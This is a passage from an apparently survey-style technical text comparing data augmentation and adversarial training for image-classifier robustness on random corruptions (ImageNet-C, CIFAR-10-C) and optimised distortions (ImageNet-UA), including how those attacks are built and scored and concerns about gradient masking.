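| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| L∞ adversarial | 74% | 71.6% |

The methods rank nearly the same on simulated and real blur, which led Hendrycks and colleagues to conclude that simulated blur is a useful stand-in for real blur. But the gains are much smaller on the real photographs. Using AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by only 7 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to show whether AugMix or DeepAugment is better, but the two together almost certainly beat ordinary training. Adversarial training raised the error by 13 points on real blur, more than on simulated blur.

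Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation helps less with changes other than image distortions. They trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in North America. An ordinary network misclassified 27.2% of new photographs from the same region and 56.7% of photographs from France. AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Differences in buildings and shop designs seem to be a different problem from fog or noise.

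On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced the error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the adversarially trained network had 68.6% error. Whether AugMix helps on renditions may depend on the set-up. When Kireev and colleagues trained a smaller network on ImageNet-100, AugMix without its consistency loss classified 31.5% of the matching renditions correctly, versus 33.2% for both ordinary training and L2 adversarial training.

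### The evidence that adversarial training harms

Rusak and colleagues tested whether networks that resist optimised pixel changes also resist common corruptions. They compared two published networks with L∞ adversarial training, each against an ordinary network of the same depth. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29.1% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 39.2% for the ordinary one. For ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%.

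The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varied widely by corruption. The ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on low contrast. The ResNet-50's fell from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% on low contrast. These two corruptions account for about half of the total loss in each network. But adversarial training raised accuracy on pixelation, by 8.6 points for the ResNet-50 and 3.6 for the ResNet-152. The ResNet-50 also gained a few points on JPEG compression and glass blur.

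A milder form of adversarial training, called *universal* adversarial training, uses a single pattern of pixel changes that makes the network misclassify many images, instead of a new pattern for each image. Rusak and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained this way averaged 22.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 21.1% for an ordinary AlexNet. But it was much less accurate than the ordinary AlexNet on fog (4.3% versus 18.1%) and contrast (4.8% versus 14.7%).

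In the same study, AugMix raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 48.3%. Small differences in training recipes are unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between AugMix and adversarial training. But Rusak and colleagues tested existing adversarially trained networks, whose developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks. Nobody had checked whether a different radius would suit fog and noise better.

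### The reply: a smaller radius

Kireev and colleagues trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a range of L∞ radii. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a radius of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A researcher who tried only the usual radius would have concluded that adversarial training slightly lowers accuracy, even though a smaller radius raises it by 8 points.

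They explain the result by a trade-off. A larger radius makes the network less sensitive to changes in the image but also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Beyond a certain point, that loss reduces accuracy on corrupted images too. The network that best resists attacks is therefore not the most accurate on randomly corrupted images.

Their results for L2 training show the trade-off for individual corruptions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with radii on the 0-to-1 scale.

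| Corruption | Radius 0 (ordinary) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

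The average peaks at a radius of 0.1, one fifth of the 0.5 common in research on L2 attacks. The best radius depends on the corruption. It is about 0.5 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, and between 0.05 and 0.08 for frost.

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every radius tested, and the loss grows steadily as the radius increases. Rusak and colleagues' most striking finding therefore holds despite the objection about the radius, although the loss is much smaller when the radius is small. At the radius with the best average, the network still loses 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast.

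At a radius of 0.1, about two thirds of L2 training's net improvement in average accuracy comes from the three kinds of noise among the 15 corruptions. On the other 12, L2 training raises accuracy by less than 4 points on average, mostly through gains on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression.

AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, avoids nearly all of the damage on fog. It trains on both clean and adversarial images but gives each group its own normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images. Kireev and colleagues measured 88.2% accuracy on fog with AdvProp, almost the same as with ordinary training, so training on adversarial images evidently does not have to cause this damage. On contrast, AdvProp reached 68.6%, which is 8 points below ordinary training but 5 above L2 training.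 Its average over all corruptions was 82.9%, lowered by its results on noise, where it helped less than L2 training.

### Tuned adversarial training against augmentation

Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C when the radius is well chosen, but this does not change how the methods rank. Kireev and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-18, using the best radius they found for each form of adversarial training. The table gives average accuracy on corrupted images.

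| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| L∞ adversarial | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| L2 adversarial | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| DeepAugment, with CAE only | 85.3% | – |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, L2 adversarial training removes about a third of the ordinary network's errors, and the full version of AugMix removes more than half. DeepAugment also outperforms L2 training, even though Kireev and colleagues used only one of its two image-to-image networks. The comparison favours adversarial training in one respect, because the radius was chosen by its score on these same corruptions. AugMix may benefit too, because some of its edits resemble the corruptions. Rusak and colleagues liken its "posterize" edit, for example, to JPEG compression.

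AugMix's lead over L2 training grows with corruption severity. At the mildest level of CIFAR-10-C, AugMix with its consistency loss reaches 92.9% accuracy and L2 training reaches 91.1%. At the most severe level, the figures are 82.1% and 71.8%. Ordinary training falls from 87.6% to 57.9% over the same range, so L2 training also helps with heavy corruption, but less than AugMix.

Adversarial training helps very little on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100. The best L2 network gains 0.9 points of accuracy over ordinary training, compared with 11.8 for AugMix. The L2 network is slightly less accurate than ordinary training at the mildest severity (70.1% against 70.9%) and slightly more accurate at the highest (27.9% against 25.4%). The 0.9-point gain is hard to interpret without repeated runs. Kireev and colleagues repeated only one experiment, with a related method on CIFAR-10, where accuracy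 varied by about 0.2 points between runs. Their claim that adversarial training can help with random corruptions has strong support for small images but only weak support for large ones.

Kireev and colleagues tried replacing the Lp norm with LPIPS, a measure of similarity that compares how two images activate the layers of a neural network. LPIPS agrees better with human judgement than pixel distances do. Searching for the worst change within an LPIPS limit is slow, so they developed an approximation called RLAT, which adds small harmful changes to both the image and the values inside the network in a single step. Models trained with RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, slightly above L2 training but still below AugMix.

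Augmentation also improves *calibration*, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, more than adversarial training does. A well-calibrated network is right on 70% of the images for which its confidence is 70%. On CIFAR-10-C, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.6 points with ordinary training, 10.5 with L2 training and 6.5 with the full version of AugMix. On ImageNet-100-C, the corresponding gaps were 10.0, 9.4 and 1.9, and L∞ training increased the gap to 12.4.

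### Later adversarial training

If low clean accuracy causes part of the harm, training methods that raise it should reduce the harm without a smaller radius. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) raises clean accuracy at the usual radii. In the simplest version, one copy of the network trains on clean images and another on adversarial images. The method keeps a running average of their parameters and, later in training, periodically loads it back into both copies. The final network is this average, so it is no larger than an ordinary one.

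On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255, this method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.3% to 89.1% and slightly improved its resistance to attacks. On ImageNet with a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 55.6% with a fast form of adversarial training, 64.0% with a slower form, and 65.5% with Wang and colleagues' method. The adversarially trained network in the DeepAugment comparison had a clean accuracy of only 53.8%, so a newer training method at the same radius would probably have achieved a lower (better) mCE than that network's 94.

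Lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the losses on distorted images, however. The ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested lost about 15 points on clean images, but 40 on fog and 31 on contrast. The small-radius networks of Kireev and colleagues lost less than 2 points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but more than 10 on fog and more than 10 on contrast. A training method that improved only clean accuracy would leave much of these losses.

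Most of the results above come from networks trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A ranking of training methods for a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 may not hold for large models trained on web images, since Li and colleagues argue that the training data for these models already includes most of these corruptions.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness are independent

The dispute over whether these defenses help or harm stems partly from the choice of corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, objected that ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or hidden objects. They found that training a network on one kind of noise protects it against the other kinds, and likewise for blur. A benchmark with several kinds of each therefore measures nearly the same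 ability several times.

They built their own test from ten image changes: one type of noise, one type of blur, interference patterns, blocked-out areas, shifts, rotations, vertical flips, and changes to contrast, brightness and colour. They left out JPEG compression because it barely affected an ordinary network. Their networks sorted photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs. For each change, they divided accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means the change did not reduce accuracy.

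An ordinary ResNet-18 and one trained on PGD attacks both had an average score of 0.85. Three other forms of adversarial training gave 0.84 or 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that robustness to attacks and robustness to common distortions are independent.

Adversarial training strongly affected the scores for individual changes, but the gains and losses happened to cancel out in this selection. PGD training raised the score on noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and on blur from 0.78 to 0.94. It lowered the score on contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, on brightness from 0.94 to 0.87 and on shifts from 0.89 to 0.81. The choice of corruptions alone can turn a tie into a clear advantage. If noise counted three times and blur four times, as in ImageNet-C, the same scores would average 0.88 for the PGD-trained network and 0.83 for the ordinary one.

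The study provides only limited evidence about the size of the effect, for two reasons. Dividing by clean accuracy hides any loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training, so two networks with equal scores may differ in how many altered images they classify correctly. The training attacks also varied in strength, from about 1/255 to 13/255 when converted to the usual scale. Most were well above the radius of 1/255 that worked best for Kireev and colleagues, although that result came from much smaller images.

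Laugros and colleagues also tested whether training on random distortions protects a network against adversarial attacks. They trained a network on random versions of all ten distortions, which raised its average score on them to 0.97. Under a PGD attack that used the network's own gradients, it scored 0.01, practically the same as the ordinary network's 0.00, while the PGD-trained network scored 0.42.

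A network can score well on random distortions and still fail almost completely under adversarial attack. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C cannot reveal this failure because their distortions are not chosen to target a network's weak points.

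## How tests with optimised distortions are built

In a test with optimised distortions, the tester makes new images for each network. PGD can do this directly for pixel changes, but for snow or a warp, the tester must first express the distortion in a form that PGD can optimise.

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark of optimised distortions. The 2023 version by Kaufmann and colleagues contains nineteen and computes its main score from eight "core" attacks.

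### From a distortion to an attack

Kaufmann and colleagues write each distortion as a function A(x, δ), which takes an image x and a list of settings δ and returns the distorted image. The attacker may produce any image in the set

{ A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

where the norm is L2 or L∞, depending on the distortion. The limit ε applies to the settings and not to the pixels, so a small ε can still allow large pixel changes. It also has different units for each distortion. A limit of 15 for Snow and 0.05 for Wood does not make Snow the stronger attack.

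PGD then searches over the settings instead of the pixels. It needs the slope of the loss with respect to each setting δᵢ, which the chain rule gives as

∂L/∂δᵢ = sum over all pixels of (∂L/∂pixel × ∂pixel/∂δᵢ)

The first factor comes from the network, as in ordinary PGD. The second comes from the distortion, which must be differentiable, meaning that a slight change in a setting changes the image slightly and smoothly. Many ordinary image operations are not differentiable. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD would have no gradient to follow. Kaufmann and colleagues had to rewrite such operations. They rejected image-generating networks, whose output is hard to keep within a precise limit, and brute-force search, which is slow.

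**Wood** overlays rings that resemble wood grain. It computes sin(√(x² + y²)) across the image, where x and y are here the coordinates of a point. The square root is the point's distance from the centre, so the sine rises and falls in concentric rings. The attacker alters the pattern of the rings by changing settings that are inputs to these waves. PGD takes 80 steps, and at the benchmark's standard strength no setting may exceed 0.05.

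**Snow** starts with a grid of numbers that are nearly all zero. A filter spreads each non-zero number into a flake. PGD adjusts only the non-zero numbers, so it cannot move a flake or add one. The standard limit on these numbers is an L2 norm of 15, which would allow 225 numbers of size 1 or 900 of size 0.5.

**Elastic** warps the image by giving each pixel a small displacement and replacing its value with the original value at the displaced position. If that position falls between pixels, Elastic takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and its right-hand neighbour has a value of 200. A displacement of 0.3 pixels to the right gives 130, and one of 0.4 gives 140. PGD can use this slope, which is 100 per pixel of displacement. The slope is zero in a patch of uniform colour, where warping has no effect. A 224 × 224 image has 100,352 displacement values,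 two for each pixel. Elastic is the only one of the nineteen that Kaufmann and colleagues adapted from an existing attack. They added smoothing, which makes neighbouring pixels move together, so that the attack would work on large photographs.

The other five core attacks are:

- **JPEG** changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store small blocks of the image, then converts them back into pixels.
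- **Glitch** turns the image greyish, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- **Kaleidoscope** lays randomly coloured polygons over the image and adjusts the colour of their insides and the brightness of their borders.
- **Pixel** divides the image into blocks and adjusts how far each block fades into its average colour.
- **Gabor** covers parts of the image with a noise made of small striped patches and adjusts the values that generate the patches.

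Kaufmann and colleagues chose these eight because they are varied and work on models of different sizes. They keep the other eleven, which include fog, blur and a whirlpool-like twist, for tuning defenses and fuller evaluations.

The attacker has full access to the network, and the rules require every defense to let the attacker compute gradients. This access makes the attack much stronger. On a sample of 1,000 images, a small vision transformer averaged 69.2% accuracy under random settings of the eight distortions, 60.0% under settings optimised against a ResNet-50, and 6.5% under settings optimised against the transformer itself.

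### The 2020 score and the 2023 score

The 2020 version of the benchmark scores a network on each attack by comparing it with networks trained on that same attack. This score, UAR (*Unforeseen Attack Robustness*), is

UAR(A) = 100 × (the network's mean accuracy under attack A at six strengths) / (the mean accuracy of networks trained on A, at the same six strengths)

A UAR near 100 means the network does about as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance, according to OpenAI's 2019 post on the method. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1 pixel changes, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

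The division corrects for differences in difficulty. Averaged over the six strengths, networks trained on the attack they were tested on reached about 75% accuracy on Fog but only 59% on JPEG, so a network with a mean accuracy of 30% under both attacks would have a UAR of about 40 for Fog and 51 for JPEG. The six strengths cover a wide range. Networks trained on Gabor had 84.0% accuracy under that attack at the weakest strength and 14.6% at the strongest. OpenAI's post recommends a wide range because a narrow one can reverse the conclusion about which network is more robust.

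The 2023 score, UA2 (*Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy*), has neither the division nor the range. It is the plain mean of a network's accuracy under the eight core attacks, each at a single strength:

UA2 = (1/8) × sum of Acc(A, ε_A) over the eight attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues set low, medium and high strengths for each attack, and "UA2" without a further label is the average accuracy across the eight attacks at medium strength. For example, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 radius of 5 has accuracies of 39.7% on JPEG, 11.9% on Elastic, 19.4% on Wood, 12.2% on Glitch, 0.3% on Kaleidoscope, 9.7% on Pixel, 15.4% on Snow and 2.5% on Gabor, which gives a UA2 of 13.9%. JPEG accounts for more than a third of the sum of these accuracies.

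The two scores measure different things in different units.

| | mUAR (2020) | UA2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow, Gabor | JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow, Gabor |
| Strengths per attack | 6 | 1 |
| Steps per search | 200 | 80 to 100 |
| Aim of the search | One randomly chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
| Unit | Percentage of the accuracy reached by training on the attack | Accuracy |
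| Score of an ordinary ResNet-50 | 13.2 | 1.6 |

The 2020 version is much easier for an ordinary ResNet-50 because it has only 100 classes. The model classifies 94.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% when there are 1,000 classes. Four attacks have the same name in both versions but different limits. No formula converts one score into the other, so the best L2-trained ResNet-50's mUAR of 50.7 and the UA2 of 13.9 for the L2-trained one above don't show that L2 training became less effective between 2020 and 2023.

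UA2 takes 740 gradient steps per image, while mUAR takes 7,200 (six attacks at six strengths, with 200 steps each). This reduction makes UA2 results harder to interpret, because a low accuracy under one of the eight attacks could mean either that the defense is weak or that hardly any form of training would help at that strength.

Both scores average over attacks, so they suit a developer who does not know which attack will be used. They greatly overstate robustness to an opponent who can try several attacks and keep whichever works. The L2-trained ResNet-50 would have an accuracy of at most 0.3% against such an opponent, because the opponent could always use Kaleidoscope.

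Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested an L2-trained network on CIFAR-10 with the eight core attacks at medium strength and four others. Its mean accuracy over the twelve attacks was 44.3%, but it classified only 0.1% of images correctly under every attack. Most of this drop comes from an older warping attack outside the core eight, which reduced accuracy to 0.8% on its own. Mean accuracy over the core eight was about 50%, but accuracy under Pixel was only 15.0%.

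A later benchmark, *MultiRobustBench* (2023), ranks defenses separately by average and worst-case performance. It uses nine types of attack at twenty strengths and, much like mUAR, measures an attack's strength by the errors of a network trained on it. Testing against all of these attacks takes a long time, and *Position* (2024), a paper on research priorities, lists the benchmark's evaluation times among the field's practical problems.

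### Checks with people and random settings

Kaufmann and colleagues showed human raters images from 200 ImageNet classes. Raters could either pick a label for an image or mark it as too corrupted. Four people judged each image, and the majority answer counted.

The table shows their results next to those of an ordinary ResNet-50 on a separate sample of 1,000 images, first with random settings and then with settings optimised against it.

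| Attack | Raters correct | Raters: corrupted or ambiguous | ResNet-50, random settings | ResNet-50, optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 4.2% | 75.2% | – |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 62.8% | 22.2% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 55.8% | 10.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% | 74.1% | 4.8% |
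| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 74.8% | 3.1% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 47.7% | 30.4% |

Kaufmann and colleagues give the raters' average accuracy on attacked images as 91.2%, although the eight figures in the table average 90.8%. By either figure, raters lost only about 4 or 5 points on average. Glitch was the exception, because raters lost 15 points on it and marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. A network's errors under Glitch are therefore weaker evidence of a defect than its errors under JPEG or Pixel.

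The raters' accuracy might be lower on images optimised against a well-defended network. OpenAI's post shows the same attack, with the same distortion limit, applied to three networks. The picture of an espresso maker becomes visibly more distorted as the defense gets stronger. An attack on a weak network succeeds before it reaches the limit.

The last two columns of the table show how much of the damage comes from the search. JPEG, Pixel and Snow barely reduce accuracy with random settings but reduce it drastically once optimised. Kaleidoscope's random polygons, in contrast, already reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3%, so for this network Kaleidoscope is in effect a very severe random distortion. For the small vision transformer, it does test optimisation, because accuracy falls from 47.7% under random polygons to 4.7% under optimised ones.

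The optimised column averages 13.2%, far above the UA2 of 1.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the full benchmark. The gap is too large to come from using a sample of 1,000 images, so the attack settings probably differed. Random and optimised settings can still be compared within the table, but the optimised figures should not be treated as UA2 scores.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs gradients by replacing PGD with a randomised grid search that tried 1,000 settings for each image. The network's average accuracy was 74.1% under this search, compared with 7.2% under PGD. They do not name the network, but it was probably more robust than the ResNet-50 in the table, which averages 56.4% under a single random setting. The large gap between the two searches makes sense for a distortion like Elastic, where 1,000 guesses cover almost none of the possible combinations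 of 100,352 displacements.

The random starting point of the search has little effect on the score. Over five starts, the standard deviation of UA2 was 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for the L2-trained one. These figures do not include the variation from retraining a network from scratch, which could be larger.

### Doubts about the strength of the search

The most serious doubt about UA2 is whether PGD searches well enough. A network's gradients can fail to lead the search to damaging changes that exist nearby. This is called *gradient masking*, and it makes a network look more robust than it is. The rule that defenses must allow gradients excludes deliberate masking, but masking may also occur by accident.

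Kaufmann and colleagues found signs of this in DINOv2 ViT-large, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. It has the highest UA2 in their main comparison (27.7). They attacked it with ordinary L∞ pixel changes, first using PGD and then parts of AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks.

AutoAttack is the standard test in *RobustBench*, the robustness ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) maintain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes it as a suite of four attacks that need no manual tuning: two versions of PGD with different losses, FAB, and Square, which works without gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues used two PGD-based attacks from the suite, APGD-CE and APGD-T. APGD-CE raises the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary PGD but adapts its step size as it runs. APGD-T pushes the image towards particular wrong classes.

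| Network | L∞ radius | PGD | APGD-CE | APGD-CE and APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2/255 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| | 4/255 | 38.9% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| | 8/255 | 23.9% | 22.6% | 18.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 2/255 | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| | 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| | 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

At a radius of 4/255, DINOv2 had 15.3% accuracy under PGD and 0% under the two stronger attacks together. The PGD results alone suggested that the search was stuck on DINOv2. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 should allow much more damage, yet DINOv2 lost only 2 points, while the ResNet-50 lost about half its accuracy. APGD-CE uses the same loss as PGD but reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.8%, so most of the problem seems to lie in how PGD took its steps.

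All eight core attacks use PGD with a fixed step size. Kaufmann and colleagues tested many step sizes to find effective ones, but a step size that works on most networks may fail on DINOv2. DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy under L∞ PGD disappeared under AutoAttack, which searches more thoroughly. Its 14.3% accuracy under the JPEG attack may also depend on a weak search, since the figure is similar and that attack also makes many small changes across the image. The experiment does not show how much of DINOv2's UA2 would disappear, because AutoAttack searches over pixel changes and not over settings for wood grain or warps. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 lost only about 5 points under AutoAttack, so UA2 comparisons between adversarially trained ResNet-50s are probably safer than comparisons between one of them and a large pretrained model.

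Other researchers share the concern about PGD. *ProFeAT* (2024) argues that accuracy under 20-step PGD should not be used to compare defenses, and treats a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack results as a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues note that, in a large study, AutoAttack gave lower and more reliable accuracies than the original publications had reported for almost all the defenses.

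AutoAttack can also fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an extra image-processing stage in front. A 50-step PGD attack with five restarts lowered their accuracy by only a few percent, and AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks also did poorly. An attack designed to get around the gradient masking succeeded almost every time. Square worked against single networks of this kind, but not against an ensemble that chose among them at random. For such cases, Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to a particular defense.

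### Later uses of the attacks

Researchers have mostly used ImageNet-UA as a source of attacks that their defenses were not trained on. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) took Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Gabor and Snow from the 2020 version, along with their calibrated strengths, and added other tests such as colour shifts, random noise and blur. When a study picks its own set of tests in this way, its averages can be compared only among the networks it tested.

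The choice of attacks and networks may affect whether adversarial training appears to help. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 for one pass through the data with Lp adversarial training and tested it on eighteen of the benchmark's attacks. Most saved versions of the network were less robust to these attacks than before fine-tuning, although some were more robust. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that Lp adversarial training raised UA2.

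Casper and colleagues see no conflict, since some of their own runs also improved. Their set-up differed in that the adversarial training was brief, the test went beyond the eight core attacks, and they had first planted hidden triggers that made the network give chosen wrong answers. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered, but it gives a reason to check whether gains in UA2 also hold on the eleven attacks outside the core set.

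## Results on optimised distortions

Adversarial training does better than data augmentation on optimised distortions but worse on random ones. Kaufmann and colleagues showed this with six versions of ResNet-50. They measured each network's accuracy under the eight core attacks with random settings, its mCE on ImageNet-C, and its UA2.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy, random settings | mCE (lower is better) | UA2, optimised settings |
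|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 76.7 | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 65.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 61.1 | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 69.2 | 4.8% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 5 | 43.2% | 89.0 | 13.9% |
| L∞ adversarial, radius 8/255 | 40.6% | 85.1 | 10.0% |

All three augmentation methods improve on ordinary training in every column. Both forms of adversarial training are worse than ordinary training in the first two columns and much better in the third. L2 training raises UA2 by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the best augmentation method.

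The three augmentation methods also rank in the opposite order on mCE and UA2. DeepAugment has the best mCE but the lowest UA2, and Mixup the reverse. Their UA2 scores differ by less than 2 points, so retraining the networks might change the UA2 order. The 10-point gap between L2 training and AugMix is much less likely to be due to chance.

The mCE of the L∞-trained network is somewhat uncertain, because in the PixMix paper Hendrycks and colleagues report 92.6 for a ResNet-50 with the same training radius and clean accuracy (54.5%). Both mCE figures are worse than the ordinary network's, so the reversal holds whichever is right.

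### Why the ranking reverses

As on CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to random distortions but have lower clean accuracy. Random settings of the eight attacks reduce the ordinary network's accuracy by 21 points (from 76.1%) and the L2-trained network's by only 13 (from 56.1%), but the L2-trained network is still less accurate on the distorted images.

Optimising the distortions favours adversarial training relative to the other methods. The ordinary network keeps about 3% of the accuracy it had under random settings, DeepAugment 5%, AugMix 6% and Mixup 8%, while adversarial training keeps 25% with L∞ and 32% with L2.

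A simplified example shows why a network can improve on random distortions but hardly improve on optimised ones. Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph under one snow pattern in 1,000. Random snow will rarely produce one of these patterns, but a good search will find one. If augmentation reduces them to one in 2,000, the error rate on random snow halves, but the search still succeeds. Adversarial training targets optimised distortions because it trains the network on the results of a search, although that search covers only pixel changes.

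Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared random and searched distortions during training more directly. They used a neural network that adds realistic snow or rain to pictures of traffic signs. They trained one classifier on random draws from this network and another on the most damaging draws that ten PGD steps could find. On the heaviest random snow, accuracy was 76.1% with random training and 75.8% with searched training, so the search did not help. On the heaviest rain it did, and the best searched version reached 70.2% against 66.1% for the best random one. Both classifiers were trained on the same kinds of weather they were tested on, so this was not a test of unseen distortions, but the experiment suggests that a search during training is often unnecessary when the test distortions are random.

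The same study also includes an exception to the usual ranking on random distortions. On the heaviest rain, which the baseline classifiers had not seen, ordinary training gave 57.9% accuracy, L∞ training 54.0% and AugMix 29.7%. AugMix also came last on the heaviest snow, at about 55%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used a very small network and left out AugMix's consistency loss, so these results may not apply to the full method. They do show that AugMix's large lead on ImageNet-C does not guarantee a lead on other kinds of picture.

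### The 2020 results

Kang and colleagues had already found that adversarial training works best against optimised distortions in the 2020 version of the benchmark, which used different attacks and a different score, mUAR. AugMix raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, while L2 adversarial training raised it from 14.0 to 50.7.

The two starting scores differ because the networks had different training sets. The AugMix network and its baseline trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Kang and colleagues excluded 900 of these from the possible answers during the test. The adversarially trained networks and their baseline trained on only the 100 classes of ImageNet-100, and so on about a tenth as many images. The AugMix network had a clean accuracy of 95.1%, compared with 76.8% for the best L2-trained network, but its mUAR was less than half as high. The training set had little effect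 on the scores of the two baselines, so it probably does not explain the 27-point gap in mUAR. A strict comparison would still need an AugMix network trained on ImageNet-100.

Kang and colleagues also tested two other augmentation methods. Stylized ImageNet repaints the training photographs in the style of other pictures, and Patch Gaussian adds random noise to small patches of each image. The table gives the UAR for each attack, where 100 is roughly the score of a network trained on that attack.

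| Training of ResNet-50 | L1 | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 22.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 27.4 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 34.3 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 23.2 |

AugMix roughly doubles the scores on Snow and Gabor and nearly doubles the score on Fog. None of the three methods helps on JPEG, where a UAR of 1.8 corresponds to an accuracy of about 1%.

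L2 training substantially improved the scores on every attack except Fog. It helped even on Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing like small pixel changes. The Fog result is consistent with Kireev and colleagues' finding that L2 training lowered accuracy on random fog at every radius they tried. Fog is not one of the eight core attacks in the 2023 benchmark, so UA2 leaves out a distortion on which AugMix helps and L2 training does not. A score that included Fog might show a smaller lead for adversarial training.

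### L2 and L∞ training

The norm and radius used in adversarial training make a large difference. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s at six radii for each norm. In the table, the radii are on the 0-to-255 scale, so an L2 radius of 2,400 is about 9.4 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ attack | UAR, L2 attack | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
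| L∞ | 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞ | 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞ | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞ | 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞ | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞ | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 150 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
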